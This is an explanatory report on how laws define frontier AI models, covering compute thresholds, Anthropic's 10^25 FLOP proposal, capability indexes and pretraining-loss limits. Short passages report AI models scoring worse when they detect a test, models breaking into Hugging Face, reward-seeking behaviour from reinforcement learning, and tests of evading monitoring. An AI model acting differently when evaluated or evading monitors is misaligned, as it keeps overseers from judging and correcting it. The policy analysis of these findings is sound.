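Epoch AI published its projection in May 2025. For each future year, it first estimated the compute of the largest training run from the money invested in the computing cluster, the performance that money buys, and the length of the run. It then assumed the year's other models would be distributed below the largest one as they have been since 2010, with a few very large runs and many small ones. Finally, it drew as many models from this distribution as it expected developers to publish and counted those above the threshold.

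The "median" scenario continues past trends, while the other two represent plausible extremes.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models that year with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
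| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The totals are cumulative, so they can only rise. Even in the conservative scenario, where investment stalls, the number of models above the threshold grows about sixfold in three years. The range between the scenarios depends partly on judgement. Epoch AI checked its assumptions against forecasts by 13 of its own staff, and lowered the investment figures after finding that the training runs would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030.

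The projection covers only "notable" models, such as those widely used, highly cited or very expensive to train. This leaves out few models near the frontier but many far behind it. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23 FLOP, and considered only 156 of them notable. As 10^26 falls behind the frontier, the projection will miss more of the models above it. On the other hand, Epoch AI counts each new training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, count as one model, much as they would under the European Commission's guidelines.

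As of June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP, according to Longterm Wiki. It had recorded its first model above 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3, only that February. The projected total of 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is hard to check because developers keep their compute figures secret. Where they disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, which overestimates compute for developers that train unusually efficiently. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests this error could be sizeable, so the true total may well be below 30.

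### Whether a model far behind the leaders is a mistake

In the median scenario, 235 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only about 11 a year come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If the threshold is meant to cover only models at the frontier as it advances, and compute is a fair guide to which models those are, then roughly 95% of the models above the threshold fall outside the target class.

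If the threshold is meant to cover models above a level of risk, a model far behind the frontier may still need covering. Grok 3 crossed 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and if Epoch AI's trend continues, the largest training run of early 2029 will use more than 400 times that much compute. A model trained that year with just over 10^26 FLOP will then be far behind the frontier. But if training methods keep getting three times more efficient each year, it will also be much more capable than the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less compute. A regulator who thinks those models are dangerous enough to cover should want to cover this one too.

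A fixed threshold may therefore cover fewer low-risk models over time, because the weakest models above it keep getting better. Better defences would have the opposite effect, because they make models of a given ability less dangerous. For example, if the owners of important software have fixed the flaws that a 2026 model could find, a model of the same ability will be less dangerous in 2029. Anthropic devotes half of its proposal for AI regulation to such defences, including emergency stockpiles and replacements for old software.

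California's legislature left models behind the frontier to a possible later law, and one version of the Illinois bill repeats the California legislature's finding about them. Because the compute threshold is fixed, existing laws may still come to cover some of these models as smaller companies and those behind the frontier start using more than 10^26 operations to train them.

The obvious way to reduce over-inclusion is to raise the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. This would exempt many older models from the presumption of systemic risk, but probably also some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026, which belong to the target class on either reading.

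### Large models with modest abilities

Few sources name a model above a threshold that clearly needs no regulation. The Center for Data Innovation warns that thresholds impose duties on developers whose models pose "nothing resembling catastrophic risk", but it names no such model.

Llama 3 405B may not need covering, because it is well above the European compute threshold but did worse on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks than DeepSeek-V3, which is well below it. If coverage should depend only on capability, and those benchmarks measure it fairly, the threshold either wrongly includes Llama or wrongly leaves out DeepSeek-V3, but the comparison does not show which. GPT-4.5 was also less capable than its size suggested, but it was still a leading model and far from harmless.

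An image or video generator might be a clearer case. If it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train and met the EU's test for a general-purpose model, the law would presume that it posed systemic risk, even though it could not write malware or explain how to culture a virus. This case is also debatable, because the EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and convincing fake video could contribute to that.

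Examples are scarce partly because few companies would spend tens of millions of dollars on a model they expected to be mediocre, though that will change as the price falls. Another reason is that researchers' search methods can miss them. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for high benchmark scores, and one of its cut-offs was the lowest score among the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. Such a search could easily miss a model that used enormous compute but gained little capability from it. The resulting list is therefore weak evidence of how many false inclusions exist.

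### The dispute over Anthropic's 10^25 proposal

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes rules that would require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage independent evaluators. On 16 October, Politico reported that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

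David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post in which he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the 10^27 FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. On Epoch AI's trend, compute grows 100-fold in about three years. But only the very largest models can have reached 10^27 FLOP, given what Anthropic disclosed about its own models four days later.

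The framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The examples below apply these criteria to four imaginary companies.

| Company | Largest model it trained | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
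| Start-up with its own model | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $30 million | $150 million | No |
| Rich laboratory with nothing to sell yet | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | None | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| Established software company | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | $700 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Company that sells access to other developers' models | None | $2 billion | $300 million | No |

The limit on size answers the objection for today's start-ups. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) expects the $500 million revenue test in the Great American AI Act to leave only a relatively small number of developers with most of the bill's duties. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* likewise describes the group covered by Anthropic's test as small. Anthropic has also become more generous to smaller companies since 2025, when it floated a revenue cut-off of about $100 million.

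Sacks was attacking the draft bill, so this answer works only if the bill keeps the framework's limit, which it probably does. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals. In a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the bill a translation of those proposals into legislative language. Cimino lists the four main criticisms of the bill without mentioning the compute threshold. Most critics Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* thought the bill was too weak rather than too broad.

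The best argument for Sacks's position depends on the word "eventually". Anthropic would adjust the $500 million for inflation, but the AI industry is growing much faster than prices, and more companies will pass that figure as more software includes AI. The framework does not specify how much of a company's income counts as "AI-derived" when AI is one feature of a larger product, or whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model has developed a model "requiring" more than 10^25 FLOP. If fine-tuning counts, a successful company could qualify without doing a large training run. Politicians can also remove a limit while negotiating a bill, as New York did with its cost floor.

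A bill could limit its coverage more closely to the largest companies by setting minimums for both revenue and AI spending. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill from July 2026, does this for its stricter duties, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A "large" developer needs revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and a "very large" one needs $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. The software company in the table would not count as "large" because it spends too little on AI.

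Anthropic's best argument is that 10^25 FLOP is meant to track danger. Its framework bases the scope on the compute currently needed to train potentially dangerous models, and says this amount may fall. The proposal also provides for a review of the criteria at least once a year, which could raise the financial limits if they began to cover the wrong companies. Sam McCandlish responded to the suspicion that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals by saying that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to IT之家. That is plausible if Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than they do, since more of its models would then be between the two thresholds.

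Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* accepts that regulation often helps established companies but concludes that Anthropic is sincere. A sincere proposal can still be too broad, because Anthropic's motives don't affect which companies the rule would cover.

Behind the argument about start-ups, the two sides disagree about which developers to regulate. In a 13 September post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and objected to policing "competitors who aren't even at the frontier". If only those two companies are at the frontier, Anthropic's proposal covers too many developers from the start, because it would apply to any other developer of sufficient size. No limit designed to spare start-ups can meet that objection. Anthropic would reply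 that a third company's model can help someone make a biological weapon whether or not it leads the field.

### What over-inclusion costs

The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" in the form of risk frameworks, audits and reports. Sacks adds that such costs are largely fixed, so they burden smaller firms more. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a figure used here only for illustration, it would take 1% of a company's revenue at $500 million and 0.025% at $20 billion. Neither the Center nor EconoTimes' account of Sacks's remarks estimates the real cost. Anthropic's support for the state laws suggests that a very large developer finds the laws' requirements bearable, as Sacks would predict.

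The number of models above a threshold is a poor measure of the compliance burden, because many duties apply once per company. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer needs one safety framework, one security programme and a risk report every six months, however many models it has. A new model needs its own system card (a public document on its abilities and test results) only if it is materially more capable in a risk category than the developer's earlier covered models or has materially weaker safeguards. A company that already complies could release another model above 10^25 FLOP that meets neither condition with little extra paperwork, while a newly covered company would have to set up the framework, security programme and reporting from scratch. Epoch AI's 235 models would therefore be a much heavier burden if they came from 100 companies than if they came from ten.

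Under the draft bill, the developer of a harmless model that the definition wrongly included would lose time and money, but the model should stay on the market. The government could have a model blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. California's law does not require smaller developers to write a safety framework, even if their models cross 10^26 operations.

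The Center also worries that a category with too many models loses its meaning. A reader can study ten transparency reports a year but not 200, so the few that describe a real danger become easier to overlook. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

There is a little more evidence about regulators. In 2025, Epoch AI already counted close to one model above the European threshold for each of the 36 people in the European Commission's evaluation unit, though some of those models may not be on sale in Europe. The 235 models projected to exceed a threshold ten times higher than Europe's would be six or seven per employee.

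## Capability thresholds and how capability is measured

Compute thresholds can include less capable models and miss more capable ones because they measure how much computation went into a model rather than what it can do. AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, where they commit to extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes these thresholds as a compromise. Capability is more closely related to danger than compute is. It is also easier to measure than risk, because AI has no accident records comparable to those that aviation regulators use.

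### Absolute, relative and score-based wordings

An absolute definition covers models that can do specific dangerous things. Executive Order 14110 put one before its compute test. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with broad training data, many possible uses and at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to be very good at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, or be one that "could be easily modified" to become so. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting these abilities.

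The parameter minimum did not measure capability, so a model with five billion parameters fell outside the definition however much it could help someone make a weapon. Companies usually leave size out of their own wording. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can help people "with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy CBRN weapons".

A relative definition compares a model with other models. Some writers count models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, as the EU does with its "high-impact capabilities". The Frontier Model Forum has also defined a frontier model as one that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". While the field moves fast,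 these two one-year definitions cover nearly the same models, since a model that beats everything from a year ago is less than a year behind. If progress stopped, a new model that only matched the best model from more than a year ago would meet the second definition but not the first.

A score-based definition covers any model that reaches a specified score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) or on an index that combines many benchmarks. An early version of SB 1047 referred to benchmark performance, and Executive Order 14409 relies on classified benchmarks. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a law could in principle cover every model that scores above a threshold such as 170.

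### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted it to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the central formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise around the point where capability equals difficulty. At that point the model should score 50%. The statistical fit estimates all three together, so a model gets a high C by scoring well on benchmarks where other capable models score poorly. The fit uses no information about compute, release date or developer.

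The index uses an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI fixed by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. All other scores are relative to these two. When the index was launched, according to Epoch AI, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, measured by how long the task takes people.

A model's score can change as new results come in, even if nobody has retested that model, and Epoch AI may revise the two anchor values. A model scoring 169.8 could therefore cross a legal threshold of 170 because somebody tested a different model. A statute would have to name an edition of the index. It would also need a rule for uncertainty, since Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval around each score, and that interval could easily include the threshold.

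### Four cases

The table applies the definitions to four situations. The second and third columns both count as relative definitions, as does the fourth.

| | Dangerous ability | Matches or exceeds the best | Beats all others deployed for 12 months | No more than a year behind | Fixed index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All leading developers pause for two years | Same models stay in | Leaders stay in; others join if they catch up | At most one model is left | Only models level with the leaders are left | Same models stay in; others may join |
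| One model leaps far ahead | No change | Only that model is left | No change until it has been out for a year | Others leave a year after it overtakes them | No change |
| A model excels only at cyberattack | In, if it meets the other conditions | Depends on which abilities count | Depends on which abilities count | Depends on which abilities count | Probably out |
| The benchmark is saturated | Tests can no longer clear a model | Too many models match | Hardly any model is better | Nobody can tell how far behind a model is | Nearly all pass, or the best get no score |

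On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If every leading developer paused for much longer, the one-year definitions would start to exclude models that had not changed. For example, a model might be seven months behind when the pause begins, which is about where ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* places Chinese developers. Five months into the pause, it would match the best model of a year earlier, and after that it would be more than a year behind.

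The Frontier Model Forum's comparison gives a stranger result after a year's pause. By then the leading models have been deployed for 12 months, so a new model qualifies only if it outperforms them. A company that exactly reproduced the best model in the world would not have a frontier model. If two of the old leaders performed equally well, both would drop out, because neither would outperform the other. This result is plainly wrong for a regulator worried about danger, and it looks odd even for one who wants to track the leading models.

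The "match or exceed" test works well when progress pauses but badly when one model leaps ahead. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, the company's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, and an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3. If unreleased models count, neither company has a frontier model on the market. If only released models count, GPT-6.2 Astra still falls three points short. Regulators could allow a margin, but the definition would then depend mostly on the size of the margin.

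The definition used by Brundage and colleagues keeps older models in the class at first, despite the leap, because it measures how far they lag in time rather than in points. But they still leave eventually. Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 169.9, and Fable 5.1 overtook it in August with 174.6. By August 2027 at the latest, Fable 5 will be more than a year behind and will leave the class, even if it is still dangerous. An absolute definition or a fixed score threshold would keep it in.

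A model that specialises in cyberattacks is a problem mainly for capability indexes. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on an index despite being very capable in its own field. Ordinary models already show milder specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, therefore scores each model on four abilities instead of one. Even an index with several scores would miss a hacking specialist if none of its benchmarks tested hacking. The executive order's definition names cyberattack, so it would cover a general-purpose model that was good at hacking and mediocre at everything else, but it would exclude a program that could only hack because it also required a wide range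 of uses.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, became saturated. Understanding AI reports that the best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. If a 2023 law had covered models scoring above 85%, it would have applied to GPT-4 and then to a growing number of models that nobody considers advanced. A 95% threshold would never have covered any model, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating.

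The index combines benchmarks to delay saturation, but it needs a supply of tests that the best models still fail. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. With those values, the formula predicts a score of 99.4% for a model with a capability of 170 and 99.98% for one with a capability of 186. A few mislabelled questions would hide that difference. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every test would get no index score, and a law based on the index, read literally, would not cover it.

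Saturation also weakens absolute definitions, though less visibly. A company shows that a model is below a danger threshold by pointing to something the model cannot do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, argues that this kind of evidence is running out. Once a model passes every available test of laboratory troubleshooting, for example, evaluators can't tell from those tests whether it would help someone make a weapon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

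### What a measurement depends on

Even with perfect wording and new tests, a developer cannot test a model before it exists and may not foresee its abilities. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that the company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year before a new one suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. He expects more new abilities soon but does not know what they will be, and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". A law that imposes duties during training cannot base them on tests of the finished model. If it relies on the developer's expectations instead, two honest developers could reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

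After training, too, a company can start using a model in-house before anyone knows what it can do. Amodei has suggested that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research, to leave time for testing.

The result of a test also depends on who runs it and how. Evaluators choose the prompts, how long the model may reason, and the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for agents with and without optimising these choices, because the same model can get quite different scores. In its comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in publicly available configurations. Opus 5.5 got 177.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra got 176.4, so a threshold of 177 would cover only Opus 5.5, even though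 the difference might come entirely from the setup.

A rule about danger should be based on what a determined user could get the model to do, including by training it further. That is why the executive order added the phrase "could be easily modified". This potential is hard to measure, because an evaluator who fails to bring out an ability may not have tried the right method.

Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who gave six models a test of whether they respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, against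 5% to 24% in real use. The models succeeded in 61% of the attempts in which they correctly identified the test's purpose, but in 23% of those in which they took it to be about resisting malicious instructions.

Hsu and Arnesen measured safety behaviour, not capability, and matched test cases to real ones only approximately. But a capability test could go wrong in the same way. A model may score too low because it misinterpreted the task, even if it isn't hiding anything. If a score below the threshold exempts a developer from the law, the developer has little reason to look for this kind of error.

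Finally, it is often unclear whether a test measures the model or the system around it. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on OpenAI's own machines without their usual safety filters. A test of the same models in the public product, with the filters on, might have found them harmless. The executive order disregarded safeguards when defining which models it covered. It did not settle how to treat a model when a customer adds tools or runs many copies together and gets a more capable system than the developer tested.

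Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component in isolation and draw conclusions about the whole. They recommend examining the whole company, including its computing hardware, its security and its in-house use of models. That makes sense for an audit, but using it to decide which models a law covers would be circular, because officials would have to audit a company to find out whether they may audit it. A legal definition should probably cover only the model, tested with good tools and without safeguards, and leave the rest of the company to the duties the law then imposes.

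### Pretraining loss, between compute and capability

Some of these difficulties would go away if regulators could use a metric that tracked capability more closely than compute does but did not depend on prompts, tools or the model's cooperation. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed one such metric, pretraining loss or "log-perplexity", which measures how badly a model predicts text.

To calculate a model's loss, researchers take text the model has not seen, note the probability p it gave to each token that came next, and average −ln p over all the tokens. A model that predicted every token correctly with certainty would have a loss of 0. OpenAI measures loss on part of its own code base. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 37% (a geometric average, assuming natural logarithms). GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds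 to about 47%.

If a better algorithm or cleaner data lets a developer train a stronger base model with the same amount of compute, the loss falls, so loss captures some improvements that compute misses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks that loss now reflects capability far better than total compute does, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run above 10^26 FLOP.

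Pachocki wants companies to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would agree not to go past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by finding a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. This is a rule about when to stop rather than a definition of a frontier model, but both need a measure that ranks models correctly.

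Pachocki gives several reasons for choosing loss. OpenAI has tracked it for years, while the benchmarks of the GPT-2 era were useless by GPT-4. The most surprising abilities have appeared as loss fell: fluent conversation at about 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and major advances in hacking and mathematics below 0.8, with the mathematical breakthrough at about 0.76. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Loss also stays meaningful no matter how much of the research AI does. This matters to him because he thinks that, as soon as 2027, AI could produce many improvements in pretraining, faster than monitoring methods can keep up.

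The correlation is real but weaker evidence than the list suggests. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out, everything about these models was improving over the same years, so almost any measure of progress would have correlated with the new abilities. Nobody predicted which ability would appear at which loss, so a limit of 0.70 would be a guess about an ability that no one has identified.

### Kaplan's counterexamples

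Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. His best argument uses two of OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (Anthropic's version of the Epoch index) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model by 12 points. No loss limit could stop o3 without also stopping GPT-4.5, because the effects of o3's large-scale reinforcement learning do not show up in the loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A loss below some level might therefore be close to sufficient for defining a model as frontier, but it is not necessary, since a model with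 a higher loss can still be highly capable.

The example refutes a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had not quite proposed that, since his limits would also use "other measurements". He had acknowledged this weakness in his article, writing that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. The two agree about the facts but disagree about how much a limit should rely on loss.

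Kaplan's own figures also suggest the mismatch has shrunk. These are Anthropic's models from June 2026 onwards for which 机器之心 gives both numbers, listed in order of loss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
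| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 possible pairs of these seven models, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the exception, the August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points less. Loss would have been a decent guide to these models' scores. It failed for GPT-4.5 and o3 because reinforcement learning at scale was new and OpenAI had applied it only to o3. Another new technique could make loss unreliable again, and a regulator would not know until afterwards.

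Even when loss ranks models correctly by capability, equal drops in loss need not correspond to equal gains in capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The rise in capability scores has not sped up nearly as much.

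Comparing companies is harder still. Anthropic's figures are around 0.25 and OpenAI's around 0.8 because each company measures on its own data in its own units, so a limit of 0.70 would be meaningless for Claude. A common test is possible. Microsoft, which divides text into tokens the same way as OpenAI, ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies that divide text differently, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte, which does not depend on how the text is divided.

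Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how training winds down, add another objective besides predicting the next token, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. Customers do not pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. Two days earlier, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had given an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on those tokens is infinite (−ln 0). Auditors would notice that trick at once, and Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes that have an innocent explanation.

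Kaplan argues that a developer can lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or by lying, but there is an easier way: the developer can take the official test with mediocre prompts and tools and give customers better ones. Capability scores are still harder to fake than loss, but the advantage is smaller than Kaplan suggests unless somebody independent runs the tests.

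Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can train a model to pursue high scores. Anthropic's automated audits gave its smallest recent model, Haiku 5.5, a misalignment score of 3.19 and its largest, Fable 5.2, a score of 2.67 (lower is better). He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested.

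Larsen and colleagues share several of these doubts but would still adopt the limit. They think a competent third party could build a shared test set and catch the worst manipulation, and that later amendments could extend the rule to what happens after pretraining. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could then advance quickly if the limit were lifted or broken.

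Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with much the same access as employees would check the numbers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this arrangement. The evaluators could also test unreleased models, which, according to Anthropic's figures, are its most capable.

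## Combining several conditions and revising them over time

Compute thresholds miss capable models trained with little compute, and developers can only test capability late and may test it badly. Several legislatures have therefore combined compute with other conditions, using "and" or "or".

Suppose a definition covers every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Adding "and cost more than $100 million" can only narrow the definition. This may reduce over-inclusion, but it may also exclude models that belong, and it can't add a capable model that the definition missed. If the drafters instead add "or performs at a certain level", the definition can only cover more models. This may reduce under-inclusion, but every harmless model above 10^26 operations stays covered, and other harmless models may be added.

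### The two versions of SB 1047

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, initially joined its conditions with "or", but the final version used "and". The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the drafters added this performance condition so that the definition would keep working as algorithms improved.

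The condition would have been awkward to apply. No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so developers would have had to guess how a model trained with that much compute would have scored. The condition also depended on the performance people could expect from a given amount of compute, not on test results. Developers could therefore have applied it before training, but it might have excluded a model that performed better than expected.

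Critics said that SB 1047 would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), had no performance condition. It covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training started.

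Since the bill calculated cost from a market price, the cost condition amounted to a second compute threshold, which would rise as computing got cheaper. The performance condition also worked like a compute threshold, but it would fall as algorithms improved. The table shows how far apart they would have moved if 10^26 operations cost $112 million in 2024, the price of computing halved every two years, and the compute needed for a given performance fell threefold each year. It leaves out the final bill's adjustment for inflation and assumes that nobody changed the 10^26 figure.

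| Year | Lowest compute covered, May 2024 version | Lowest compute covered, final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

By 2028 the final version would have required almost 300 times as much compute as the May version.

One example model from 2026 is cheap and capable. Its developer used 4 × 10^25 operations, which cost about $22 million at that year's prices, and the model outperforms anything that 10^26 operations could have produced in 2024. A second model from 2026 is costly and weak. Its developer used 4 × 10^26 operations, which cost about $224 million, but trained it on poor data, and the model performs worse than the leading models of 2024. The table adds a third model, which took 1.5 × 10^26 operations but cost only $84 million, and a definition that neither version of the bill contained.

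| Model | More than 10^26 operations | May 2024 version (compute or performance) | Final version (compute and cost) | Compute and performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap and capable | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Costly and weak | In | In | In | Out |
| Large, capable and fairly cheap | In | In | Out | In |

Both versions cover the costly, weak model, but only the May version covers the cheap, capable one. The final version guarded against covering too many models, but only by excluding those that had become cheap to train. To exclude a weak model, the drafters would have had to require capability as well as compute, and that rule would still not have covered the cheap, capable model.

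From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million in the statute, apart from the yearly inflation adjustment. In practice, the agency could have narrowed the definition but not widened it. On the assumptions above, $100 million would have bought about 2 × 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, so even if the agency had lowered the compute figure from 10^26 to 10^25 to catch more efficient models, the definition would still have covered only models above 2 × 10^26.

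The final version did contain one "or", since it also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Smaller modifications counted as "covered model derivatives", and developers had to take reasonable care that these did not pose unreasonable risks either. But the text that AGORA reproduces also required fine-tuned derivatives to cost more than $10 million, probably because of a drafting error. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative, although a modification of that size may be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

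### What New York removed

According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act, enacted in December 2025, used the same 10^26 figure and added two conditions. One narrowed the definition by setting a minimum compute cost of $100 million, as SB 1047 had. The other widened it to include some distilled models because of the models they had learned from. The March 2026 amendments deleted both conditions.

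The amended Act covers some models that the original did not and leaves out others that the original covered. The amendment deleted a condition joined by "and", which widened the definition, and an alternative joined by "or", which narrowed it. The Act now covers the third model in the table, which cost only $84 million, but no longer covers a student model whose developer used 2.2 × 10^25 operations to distil it from a teacher that took 3 × 10^26.

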